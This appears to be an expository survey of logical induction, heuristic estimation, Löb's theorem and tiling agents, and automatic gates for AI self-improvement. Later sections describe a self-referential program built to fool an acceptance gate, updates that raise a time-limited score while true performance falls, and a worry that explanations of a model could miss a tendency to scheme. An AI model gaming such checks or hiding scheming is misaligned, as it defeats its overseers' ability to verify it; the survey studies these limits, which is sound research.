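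The market corrects the relation between the prices of A and B without anyone calculating the digit. The prices are still inaccurate, since A should cost about 10 cents and B about 50. A trader that bets according to how often each digit normally occurs can correct them, but it needs a long series of statements about different digits to profit reliably.

### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. For example, each price converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. The prices of theorems approach $1, the prices of disprovable statements approach $0, and the price of a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove approaches a value strictly between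 the two.

Logical inductors also learn patterns before anyone can prove the individual cases. For any series of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Each case "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, and the market learns to price it near $1 long before the run finishes. "Logical Induction" compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

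If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the market's price on day n for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. This holds even when f grows so fast that checking every proof of that length would take far too long. The price of "PA is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, approaches a value below $1 because PA cannot prove that statement.

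When no efficient method can predict the answers, the market's prices come to match how often such statements are true. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, for example, statements such as A end up priced at about 10 cents. The prices are also calibrated in the long run. If the share of true statements among those priced near 80 cents settles down, it settles at about 80 per cent. In some series, the share never settles. Suppose one distant digit decides whether the next ten statements are true, another decides the next hundred, another the next thousand, and so on. A price of 50 cents for each statement is reasonable, but the share of true statements keeps swinging.

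A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later prices. It will not price a statement at 30 cents today while expecting to price it at 70 cents next month. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 95 per cent, it already gives the statement at least 95 per cent. (By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot have the corresponding trust in its own proofs.)

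Some sentences are about their own prices, such as "on day n, this sentence will cost less than 50 cents". Traders should buy this sentence if it costs less than 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise, since it is then false. No price would be stable without the continuity requirement. Under that requirement, the price of such sentences approaches 50 cents as n grows, too closely for traders to tell which side it will fall on.

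### The missing deadline

All of these properties hold only in the limit. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets all its prices to 0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the price of any particular statement on any particular day.

A better algorithm could not remove this limitation entirely. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the statement is a theorem. We could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by running the deductive process and watching the price. If the statement is a theorem, a proof would eventually appear. If it is not, its price would approach a limit below $1, so for some margin the price would be too low after the deadline. No program can decide which statements are theorems of PA, so no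 program can calculate these deadlines.

The running time is also enormous. To set the prices, the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another and tests each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences that the traders mention. With 300 sentences, there are 2^300 combinations. The paper describes its account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

This weakens the claim that logical inductors outpace deduction, because the results about them are stated in days, and a single day may take longer than finding the proofs in question. A reasoner with that much time might do better to look for the proofs directly. The claim still holds in part, because the algorithm reaches day n in some computable amount of time, and the result about series of theorems holds even if their proofs take far longer than that to find. In those cases, the market eventually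 predicts theorems that it had no time to prove.

Even so, the theory does not answer the question with which Garrabrant and colleagues begin. They ask how much our confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, should increase given Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. A logical inductor would eventually take Zhang's theorem into account, but the criterion does not determine how much the inductor's probability for the conjecture should rise.

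### Criticisms and alternatives

MacFie objects to bets on statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove, because nobody can say when they pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by valuing shares in every plausible case, so a trader can gain from "X or Y" even if neither the bet on X nor the bet on Y is ever settled. This is enough for their theorems, but it weakens the comparison with real betting, because a real bettor can't spend a gain that exists only in a plausible case.

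Another criticism is that a logical inductor does not always approach certainty about a true general statement, like Gödel's example about π, as it verifies more and more cases. If Gödel's statement is true but PA cannot prove it, a logical inductor for PA will approach certainty about each case but not about the statement itself. William Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can approach certainty about all true statements of this kind and also meet weak forms of the other requirements.

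A logical inductor also has no way to concentrate on a particular conjecture that someone wants to know about, and its prices do not indicate which action to take. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a related theory of how to act under logical uncertainty, for agents that face a series of decisions, including bets on digits of π. Efficiently computable hypotheses recommend actions and predict rewards. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict more than it expects to get, and follow those whose recommendations earn at least the reward they predict. The theory's guarantees still hold only in the long run.

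MacFie himself proposes fixing a limit on computation, such as polynomial time, and finding the best method within it. He judges a method by its average score over a collection of questions that have definite answers. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the statements each say that a particular far digit is a 7, and one in ten is true, a method that always answers 10 per cent has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while one that always answers 50 per cent has a penalty of 0.25. Unlike the logical induction criterion, average scores can be used to compare methods on a finite set of questions.

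A method for assigning probabilities has to be scored on a set of questions. For a single question, the best method is a program that prints the right answer, however hard that program would be to find. The score therefore depends on which other questions are in the set. Choosing them is easy for digits of π but hard for P = NP. One could group P = NP with all conjectures that experts widely believe or doubt, or only with those about the limits of computation, including ETH, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that papers would one day announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. MacFie doubts that such numbers would be objective, since people who group the questions differently could reasonably arrive at different probabilities.

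## Estimating an answer by assuming that quantities are independent

Mathematicians can give a conjecture a probability by grouping it with similar ones, but they often work from the conjecture itself and assume that its parts are independent. For example, if we have probabilities for two events and no information about how they relate, we multiply the probabilities to estimate how likely it is that both occur, and revise the estimate if someone finds a relation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether this method could become as exact as formal proof. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hopes to use such estimates to assess AI systems.

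### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes of the form x and x + 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln x of the integers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If we assume that the two events are independent, the probability is about 1/(ln x)^2. Adding up this probability for every x up to a billion gives an estimate of about 2.59 million pairs.

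But the events are related through small divisors. Assuming independence gives a probability of 1/4 that x and x + 2 are both odd, but the true probability is 1/2, so we should double the estimate. Independence also gives a probability of 4/9 that 3 divides neither number. This happens only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of p(p − 2)/(p − 1)^2 for every odd prime p. The combined factor is 1.37 after the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, and it approaches 1.32 over all primes. This raises the estimate to about 3,425,000 pairs, compared with the actual number of 3,424,506.

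The expected number of twin prime pairs grows without limit, so the twin prime conjecture gets a probability of 1 if we also treat different pairs as independent. This probability accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that we have overlooked a relation between the numbers. For example, the uncorrected method also gives a probability of 1 to the claim that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

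### Sums of two cubes

Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But the presumption of independence predicts that solutions exist when n is 3.

For a fixed a and any positive b up to a, a^3 + b^3 lies between a^3 and 2a^3. This range contains about a^3 whole numbers, of which a have the form a^3 + b^3 and about 0.26a are cubes. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for each a is a × 0.26a/a^3, or 0.26/a. The sum of these terms over all a grows without limit, though very slowly, so the method predicts infinitely many solutions. The expected number with a and b up to a million is about three. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

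The estimate misses a relation between solutions. Suppose a^3 + b^3 = c^3, and write A for a^3 and B for b^3. Then the cubes of these two numbers add up to the cube of 3abc(A^2 + AB + B^2):

- A^3 + 6A^2B + 3AB^2 − B^3
- −A^3 + 3A^2B + 6AB^2 + B^3

A single solution would therefore generate infinitely many others, but the estimate treated each value of a as having an independent chance of giving a solution. Christiano and colleagues add that a more careful analysis shows every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

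Most corrections are much smaller. For fourth powers, the first estimate of the chance that any solution exists is 2.8 per cent. It falls to 2.3 per cent once we check a = 6 and find no solution, and to 1.4 per cent once we leave out multiples of smaller solutions. Two further corrections, for how fourth powers are spaced and for their remainders on division by 5, raise it to 2.2 per cent.

The method can also be more accurate than a great mathematician's conjecture. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The presumption of independence instead predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies found solutions in 1988. The smallest is 95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4.

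### What a heuristic estimator takes in and returns

Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator as a counterpart to the proof checker. It takes a precisely defined quantity and any number of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value, but it doesn't search for arguments itself.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, each of the twenty digits should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and then calculating that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

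The 2022 proposal asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y.
- A proof that a quantity is at least 0 can serve as an argument that keeps its estimate at 0 or above.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- Without an argument that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

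The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects a further argument to raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate already. A logical inductor trusts its later prices in a similar way, but it would learn to rely on heuristic arguments only after many of them had predicted well, whereas a heuristic estimator has to respond to the content of each argument.

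### A circuit with five gates

Arithmetic circuits, which only add and multiply, are a simple place to try this out. Let z1 and z2 be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose we want the mean of y in this circuit:

- u = z1 + z2
- v = 1 + z2
- w = u × v
- t = u × u
- y = w × t

The crudest method tracks only means and treats the two inputs of every product as independent. Since u has mean 0, this gives w, t and y a mean of 0 as well. Christiano and colleagues also assume independence in a small circuit of logic gates, and estimate a probability of 30/64 that it outputs 1. The true probability is 1/4, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

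A better method also tracks covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Both u and v contain z2, which gives them a covariance of 1, so the mean of w is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. The variance of u is 2, so the mean of t is 0 × 0 + 2 = 2.

To estimate y, we need the covariance of w and t, which depends on how more than two quantities vary together. The method now uses a new default assumption, that the quantities are jointly normal. The covariance of u × u with w is then twice the mean of u times the covariance of u and w. This product is 0 because u has mean 0. The estimate for y is therefore 1 × 2 + 0 = 2.

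| Quantity | Means only | Means and covariances | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| t | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The exact mean of y is 6, since y equals u^3 + u^3 × z2, where the first term has mean 0 by symmetry and the second has mean 3 × 2 × 1 by a standard formula for normal variables. The true covariance of w and t is 4, because both tend to be large when u is far from 0. Cumulants extend covariance to three or more quantities, and these higher cumulants are all 0 when the quantities are jointly normal. The three-way cumulant of t, u and v is 4, and a method that tracks it computes the mean of y exactly.

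### Why the properties are hard to combine

Large circuits have too many cumulants to track them all. In cumulant propagation, the method that Christiano and colleagues describe, an argument is a list of the cumulants to track, and all others are set to 0. This can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If we set the untracked covariance of X and Z to 0, the estimated mean of (X − 2Y + Z)^2 is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, but the mean of a square can't be negative. A default of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 would give 0.42, which is possible. Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time fix for higher-order cumulants.

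Neyman (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator can be linear, respect proofs and keep every probability between 0 and 1. PP is a class of problems at least as hard as NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also make it possible to count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem in polynomial time.

The proof uses a list of k 3-SAT conditions in which the values of the variables are random, as is whether each condition requires a variable to be true or false. Each condition then holds with probability 7/8, and all of them hold with probability (7/8)^k. This has a short proof, and so does the fact that any case that breaks a particular condition scores 0. By linearity, an estimate for a group of cases is the average of the estimates for the individual cases. The estimates for the cases that break a particular condition average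 0, so if no estimate can be negative, each of them must be 0. If no estimate can exceed 1 either, the estimates for all other cases must be 1 for the overall average to be (7/8)^k. The estimator is then right about every case, so by linearity it gives an exact count of the solutions to any 3-SAT problem.

This theorem is conditional, but the refutation of ETH doesn't affect it, since the new counting algorithms take more than polynomial time. Neyman did construct an efficient estimator that is linear and respects proofs, to within a small tolerance. Its estimates are partly arbitrary, because many answers satisfy its constraints and it takes one of them.

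### Rare outputs of neural networks

Sampling is the usual way to find out how often a neural network does something, but a million samples will probably miss an output that occurs once in a billion runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two alternatives on small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate how likely the rare output is. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

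One form of activation extrapolation splits the internal values for each input into a part that favours the target output and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs yield a million combinations, but these are representative only if the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies outputs with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, points out that the method guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated. The difference matters most for rare events. For example, if X is a standard normal variable, X and X^2 are uncorrelated, but X > 3 and X^2 > 9 occur together about 370 times as often as they would if X and X^2 were independent.

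*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied cumulant propagation to multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and, in the main tests, replaces negative results with 0. The task was to estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs from its weights, without running it. The method was compared with sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic, and the average of 2^34 samples (about 17 billion) served as the true value.

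With 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the width. Width helps because each unit in a wide network sums many small contributions and so behaves almost like a normal variable.

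Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to estimate the probability that an output value exceeds 3, with about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. Sampling becomes worse than guessing 0 when the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 in a million.

The method uses fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its unoptimised code often takes longer to run. A more serious limitation is that the method depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order relations important, and the algorithm cannot yet learn which ones to track. The results therefore show that assuming independence by default can beat sampling when that assumption is nearly right, but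 the models people use are some way from that case.

### Relations that nobody has noticed

A default assumption can be wrong without any sign of a problem in the calculation, as happened with the estimates for cubes and for neighbouring primes, which both reached a probability of 1. A heuristic estimate takes account only of the relations someone has pointed out, whereas a proof has to exclude every relation that could make its conclusion false.

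Christiano and colleagues reply that further arguments can correct the estimate, and that such arguments can usually be found in mathematics. One example is Chebyshev's bias, the observation from 1853 that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are slightly more common than those that leave remainder 1. This happens because an even split between the two remainders applies to primes and their powers counted together. Squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often.

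This reply assumes that a correcting argument exists and is short enough to find. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned that assumption into a precise conjecture, following the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which scramble 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. When n is 100, 2^200 inputs end in 100 zeros, and a random-looking circuit sends each to an output ending in 100 zeros with probability 2^-100. We therefore expect about 2^100 such cases, so a circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence.

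The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts every circuit with no such case when given some advice of polynomial length, but rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the advice. This is true if NP = coNP, because the advice could then be a short proof that no such case exists. The conjecture requires less than such a proof, since the advice only has to show that the circuit is unusual in a relevant way. Even so, many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing random circuits with random neural networks as the standard of what is unsurprising.

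Small coincidences need no explanation. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to describe and each have a 1 per cent chance of being true. There are about 1,000 of them, so around ten should be true by luck.

Even if the right argument exists, a reasoner may see the wrong ones first. For example, suppose a sum has 900 terms, and 300 of them are 2 and 600 are −1, so the total is 0. Someone who reveals only the 2s can push the estimate up to 600. A debate between two sides doesn't solve this. If each side reveals its 100 best terms, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100. Christiano and colleagues accept that an estimator which ignores how people chose its arguments has no general protection against this kind of selection.

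The reply is therefore convincing for twin primes, where mathematicians have looked for further relations for a century and the counts agree with the estimate. It is weaker for a circuit whose designer may have hidden a relation, or for a trained network that nobody has studied closely. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the related worry that an explanation of why a model performs well might leave out a tendency to scheme, because that tendency contributes nothing to performance. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer answers to most such questions.

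When an event is common enough to observe, sampling can show that assuming independence gives a bad estimate. Wu and colleagues could compare their estimates with 17 billion samples, but an event with probability 10^-15 would almost certainly not appear among them. For events that rare, a reasoner who relies on the estimate has to assume that it omits no important relation between the quantities.

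## Why a reasoner has to assume its own reliability

A reasoner that uses a proof or an estimate also relies on whatever produced it. A mathematician who uses a theorem she proved last year assumes that her earlier reasoning was sound, and seldom rechecks it. To prove that its own methods can be trusted, a formal system would have to prove its reflection principle, which consists of the sentence "if this system proves A, then A" for every statement A. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove this sentence for a particular A only if it can also prove A itself.

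### Löb's theorem

Let T be Peano arithmetic (PA) or a stronger formal system. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA can prove the conjecture itself.

The proof uses three facts about T:

- If T proves X, then T proves □X, because it can check the proof of X by calculation.
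- T proves that its theorems obey modus ponens: if □(if X, then Y) and □X, then □Y.
- T proves the first fact about itself: if □X, then □□X.

Gödel's method also gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if □L, then A". Now suppose that T proves "if □A, then A".

1. T proves "if L, then (if □L, then A)", by the construction of L.
2. T proves "if □L, then □(if □L, then A)", by the first two facts applied to step 1.
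3. T proves "if □L and □□L, then □A", by the second fact applied to step 2.
4. T proves "if □L, then □A", because the third fact supplies □□L.
5. T proves "if □L, then A", from step 4 and the supposition.
6. T proves L, because L is equivalent to the statement in step 5.
7. T proves □L, by the first fact.
8. T proves A, from steps 5 and 7.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case where A is 0 = 1. In that case, "if □A, then A" amounts to the statement that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

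We can't simply add the missing instances of the reflection principle as axioms either. If the new axioms concern only the old system, the enlarged system still cannot prove its own reflection principle. If they concern the enlarged system, then by Löb's theorem it proves every statement and is inconsistent.

### An agent that builds its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They considered "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, so the design repeats like a tile.

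Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves a goal G, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses T and follows the same rule. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "if b, then G". To approve the successor, the agent must then infer that b would achieve G, and this inference is an instance of the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only for actions that the first agent could have justified directly. If the agent had to work out all those justifications in advance, it would have little reason to build a successor.

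The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T0 be PA, and let each later system (T1, T2, T3 and so on) be the previous system plus that system's reflection principle. An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses PA. The agent that uses PA cannot approve another that uses PA. Each generation can prove less than its parent, although people usually want a successor to be more capable.

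Starting with T1,000 only postpones the end. If we combined all these systems into one, an agent using the combined system could approve a successor that used any one of them. The first agent could then make the line of successors as long as it liked, but the line would still end, because the first successor's system would have a finite number.

### Limiting the length of proofs

A real successor will only use proofs up to some length n, and PA can prove that such proofs are reliable. For a statement A of limited complexity, PA can prove "if A has a proof of at most n symbols, then A", and the length of this proof is at most a fixed power of n. The proof uses the method behind Pudlák's short proofs of finite consistency statements.

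Even a proof of this length may be too long for the parent. If the proof took n^2 symbols, an agent that could handle 10^16 symbols could approve a successor limited to 10^8, which could approve one limited to 10^4. Each successor would have the same axioms as its parent but less computing power. Shorter proofs may exist, but known lower bounds rule out proofs of finite consistency far shorter than n.

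*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths. Let A(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that, for all large enough k, A(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then PA also proves that A(k) is true for all large enough k. Writing k takes about log k digits, so a lower limit would leave no room for the argument. Limiting proof length therefore does not allow an agent to justify its own proofs of every length with one general argument.

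The same theorem helps agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Each searches all proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

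Each program's search succeeds when k is large, even though its opponent's choice depends on its own. Let A(k) be the statement that both cooperate. If A(k) has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so A(k) is true. This argument works for every large k, so by Critch's theorem A(k) has a proof short enough for both programs to find, and they cooperate. Earlier schemes tested whether the two programs were identical, so a trivial difference in the code could prevent cooperation. Critch's method does not depend on how the opponent is written.

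The programs succeed because the statement they prove is about their own choices, and finding a proof of it makes it true. An agent checking whether its successor's proofs are right about the rest of the world cannot make them right by finding a proof.

### Finite worlds

Hibbard also responds to this obstacle with his argument that agents can do without infinite sets. He puts the number of possible states of the universe over the next trillion years at no more than 2^(10^124). A theory of a finite domain can encode only finitely many proofs as numbers, so it cannot express the statement that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction. The theory is consistent because a finite structure satisfies its axioms.

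The proof could still be too long. The first agent has to establish that its successor's conclusions will be true, and checking every case might take more steps than could fit in the universe. Hibbard correctly calls this a different problem from Gödel's, but an agent that can't find the proof must still decide whether to trust its successor without one.

### Proving consistency case by case

The logician Sergei Artemov questions whether the consistency of PA should be a single statement. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) treats it as a series of claims: the first string of symbols is not a proof of a contradiction, the second is not, and so on. One can prove such a series with a selector proof. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) defines this as a selector, which is a program that outputs a proof of the nth claim when given n, together with a verifier,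 which is a proof that the selector always does so.

For PA, the selector can measure the complexity of the statements in the nth string and generate an argument that no proof of that complexity ends in a contradiction. PA can prove that the selector always works, so PA proves its own consistency in Artemov's sense.

Selector proofs do not make PA stronger. As *Provability of Consistency* (2026) notes, each claim in the series is already an ordinary theorem of PA, and the usual single statement covering all n remains unprovable. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) measured how far selector proofs extend beyond ordinary ones, using a scale that uses transfinite numbers to rank proofs with infinitely many premises. Ordinary proofs in PA correspond to all the levels below the number ε0, and selector proofs add only ε0 itself.

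Whether this helps an agent depends on when it has to decide. If a successor submits each proof before acting on it, the parent can check the proofs one at a time without a general guarantee. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, so this may be practical while the parent is still running and can keep up. A parent that has to approve its successor once, in advance, needs the general guarantee. PA can prove that every case has a proof, but it would need the reflection principle again to conclude that every case is true.

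### Trust as a probability

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilities. A reasoner can expect its later beliefs to be reliable without already holding them, as logical inductors learn to do with the probabilities they will later assign.

This kind of trust can also last for many generations. If each successor had an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them were still reliable would fall to one half after about 69 generations. With a risk of one in a million, this would take about 693,000. But the agent needs some basis for its estimate of the risk.

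*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes) would not want to modify itself. The agents it considers follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. One version chooses a complete plan for every situation in a single calculation. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, this agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification, because some plan without self-modification leads to the same behaviour. But the agent does not really trust its later self, because the original calculation has already made every decision.

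In a more realistic version, the agent chooses each action when the situation arises. Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion here from five assumptions. One is that a self-modification can change the response to only one situation. Another is that the agent knows how good its best later choice will be, or overestimates it, without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit the assumption is rather strong. An agent with limited computation will often not know how good its later choices will be.

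A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to make errors. If its estimate of the later choice falls short by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. For an agent that learns, the average error tends to 0 under further conditions, such as assuming that the probabilities of its choices in different situations are independent, or making the agent explore. As with logical induction, the guarantee concerns the long run, so it provides little assurance about a single decision to build a successor that the agent cannot undo.

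Some researchers now prefer a probabilistic approach. A participant in the online discussion *seeking collaborators* reports losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seem strong enough and rely on solutions that look less suspicious.

### Automatic tests for self-improvement

AI systems that propose changes to their own code or prompts often rely on an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a second model, to accept or reject each change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject every other change.

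Suppose the current program outputs 0, and an output of 1 would be an improvement. A programmer who knows the gate's code can write a new program that runs the gate on the new program's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the new program, it outputs 0 and is no better than the current one. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to write, but the gate would still be wrong about it.

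A gate can avoid false approvals by requiring a proof of improvement in a sound system, but Moser and colleagues show that it will then miss infinitely many real improvements. A gate can also ignore anything a program does after a time limit. The self-referential program then fails because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit. But a time limit creates another problem, even if nobody is trying to deceive the gate.

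Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program solves all of them correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the program fast on one more task but causes it to fail on another.

| Updates so far | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Failed | Score within the time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
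| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the score it measures keeps rising, while the true score falls by half. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

If nothing restricts what updates can do, no measurement at the first update can show whether a later one will improve performance. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two systems with the same language model, starting agent, tests and first successor. In one, a later update improves performance further, while in the other no later update changes performance.

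A system may also change how it chooses its successors. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that any guarantees for the old process must then be checked again. It lists as an open question how such requirements can persist over long series of updates.

### Trusting an accurate system

People who rely on an AI system are in a similar position to an agent judging its successor, since they often can't check its reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that three properties of such a system conflict:

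- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust the system if they assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system A always gives an answer when asked whether a program halts. Let G be a program, like the one in Turing's halting argument, that asks A whether G halts, then loops forever if A answers "yes" and stops otherwise. If A is accurate, it cannot answer "yes", because G would then loop forever. So A gives some other answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G halts, but A cannot give that answer. A is therefore not a human-level reasoner under the definition.

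The result depends heavily on what counts as a provably correct solution. Without assuming that A is accurate, a person has proved only the conditional "if A is accurate, then G halts", and nothing prevents A from proving this too. To conclude that G halts, the person adds the unproved premise that A is accurate. If solutions may not use unproved premises, the conflict disappears unless someone can prove that A is accurate. A cannot safely add the premise, because if it then answered that G halts, G would loop and the premise would be false. A formal system that assumes its own reflection principle fails in a similar way.

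The theorem also does not show that people reason better than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the arguments of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held that Gödel's theorems show human minds can do what no machine can. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also solve the problem about G, though it would face a similar problem about itself. Likewise, a person could never correctly predict a program designed to do the opposite of what that person predicts.

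The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, because a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. A system could outperform people on every problem they care about and still fail because of G. As Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge, their result is worst-case, and an accurate, trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Allowing some error does not remove the conflict entirely. Suppose the system always finishes, and its estimate of a program's probability of halting need only be within 0.25 of the true value. Panigrahy and Sharan show that the system will still always decline to answer about some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

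*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that a trustworthy AI must sometimes decline to answer. It describes collections of basic arithmetic problems that a specialised program can always answer correctly if each problem has only one wording. An AI that has to answer every equivalent wording of these problems will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. An AI that is allowed to decline can avoid errors by working for a set number of minutes and then saying "I don't know" if it has not found an answer it can justify.

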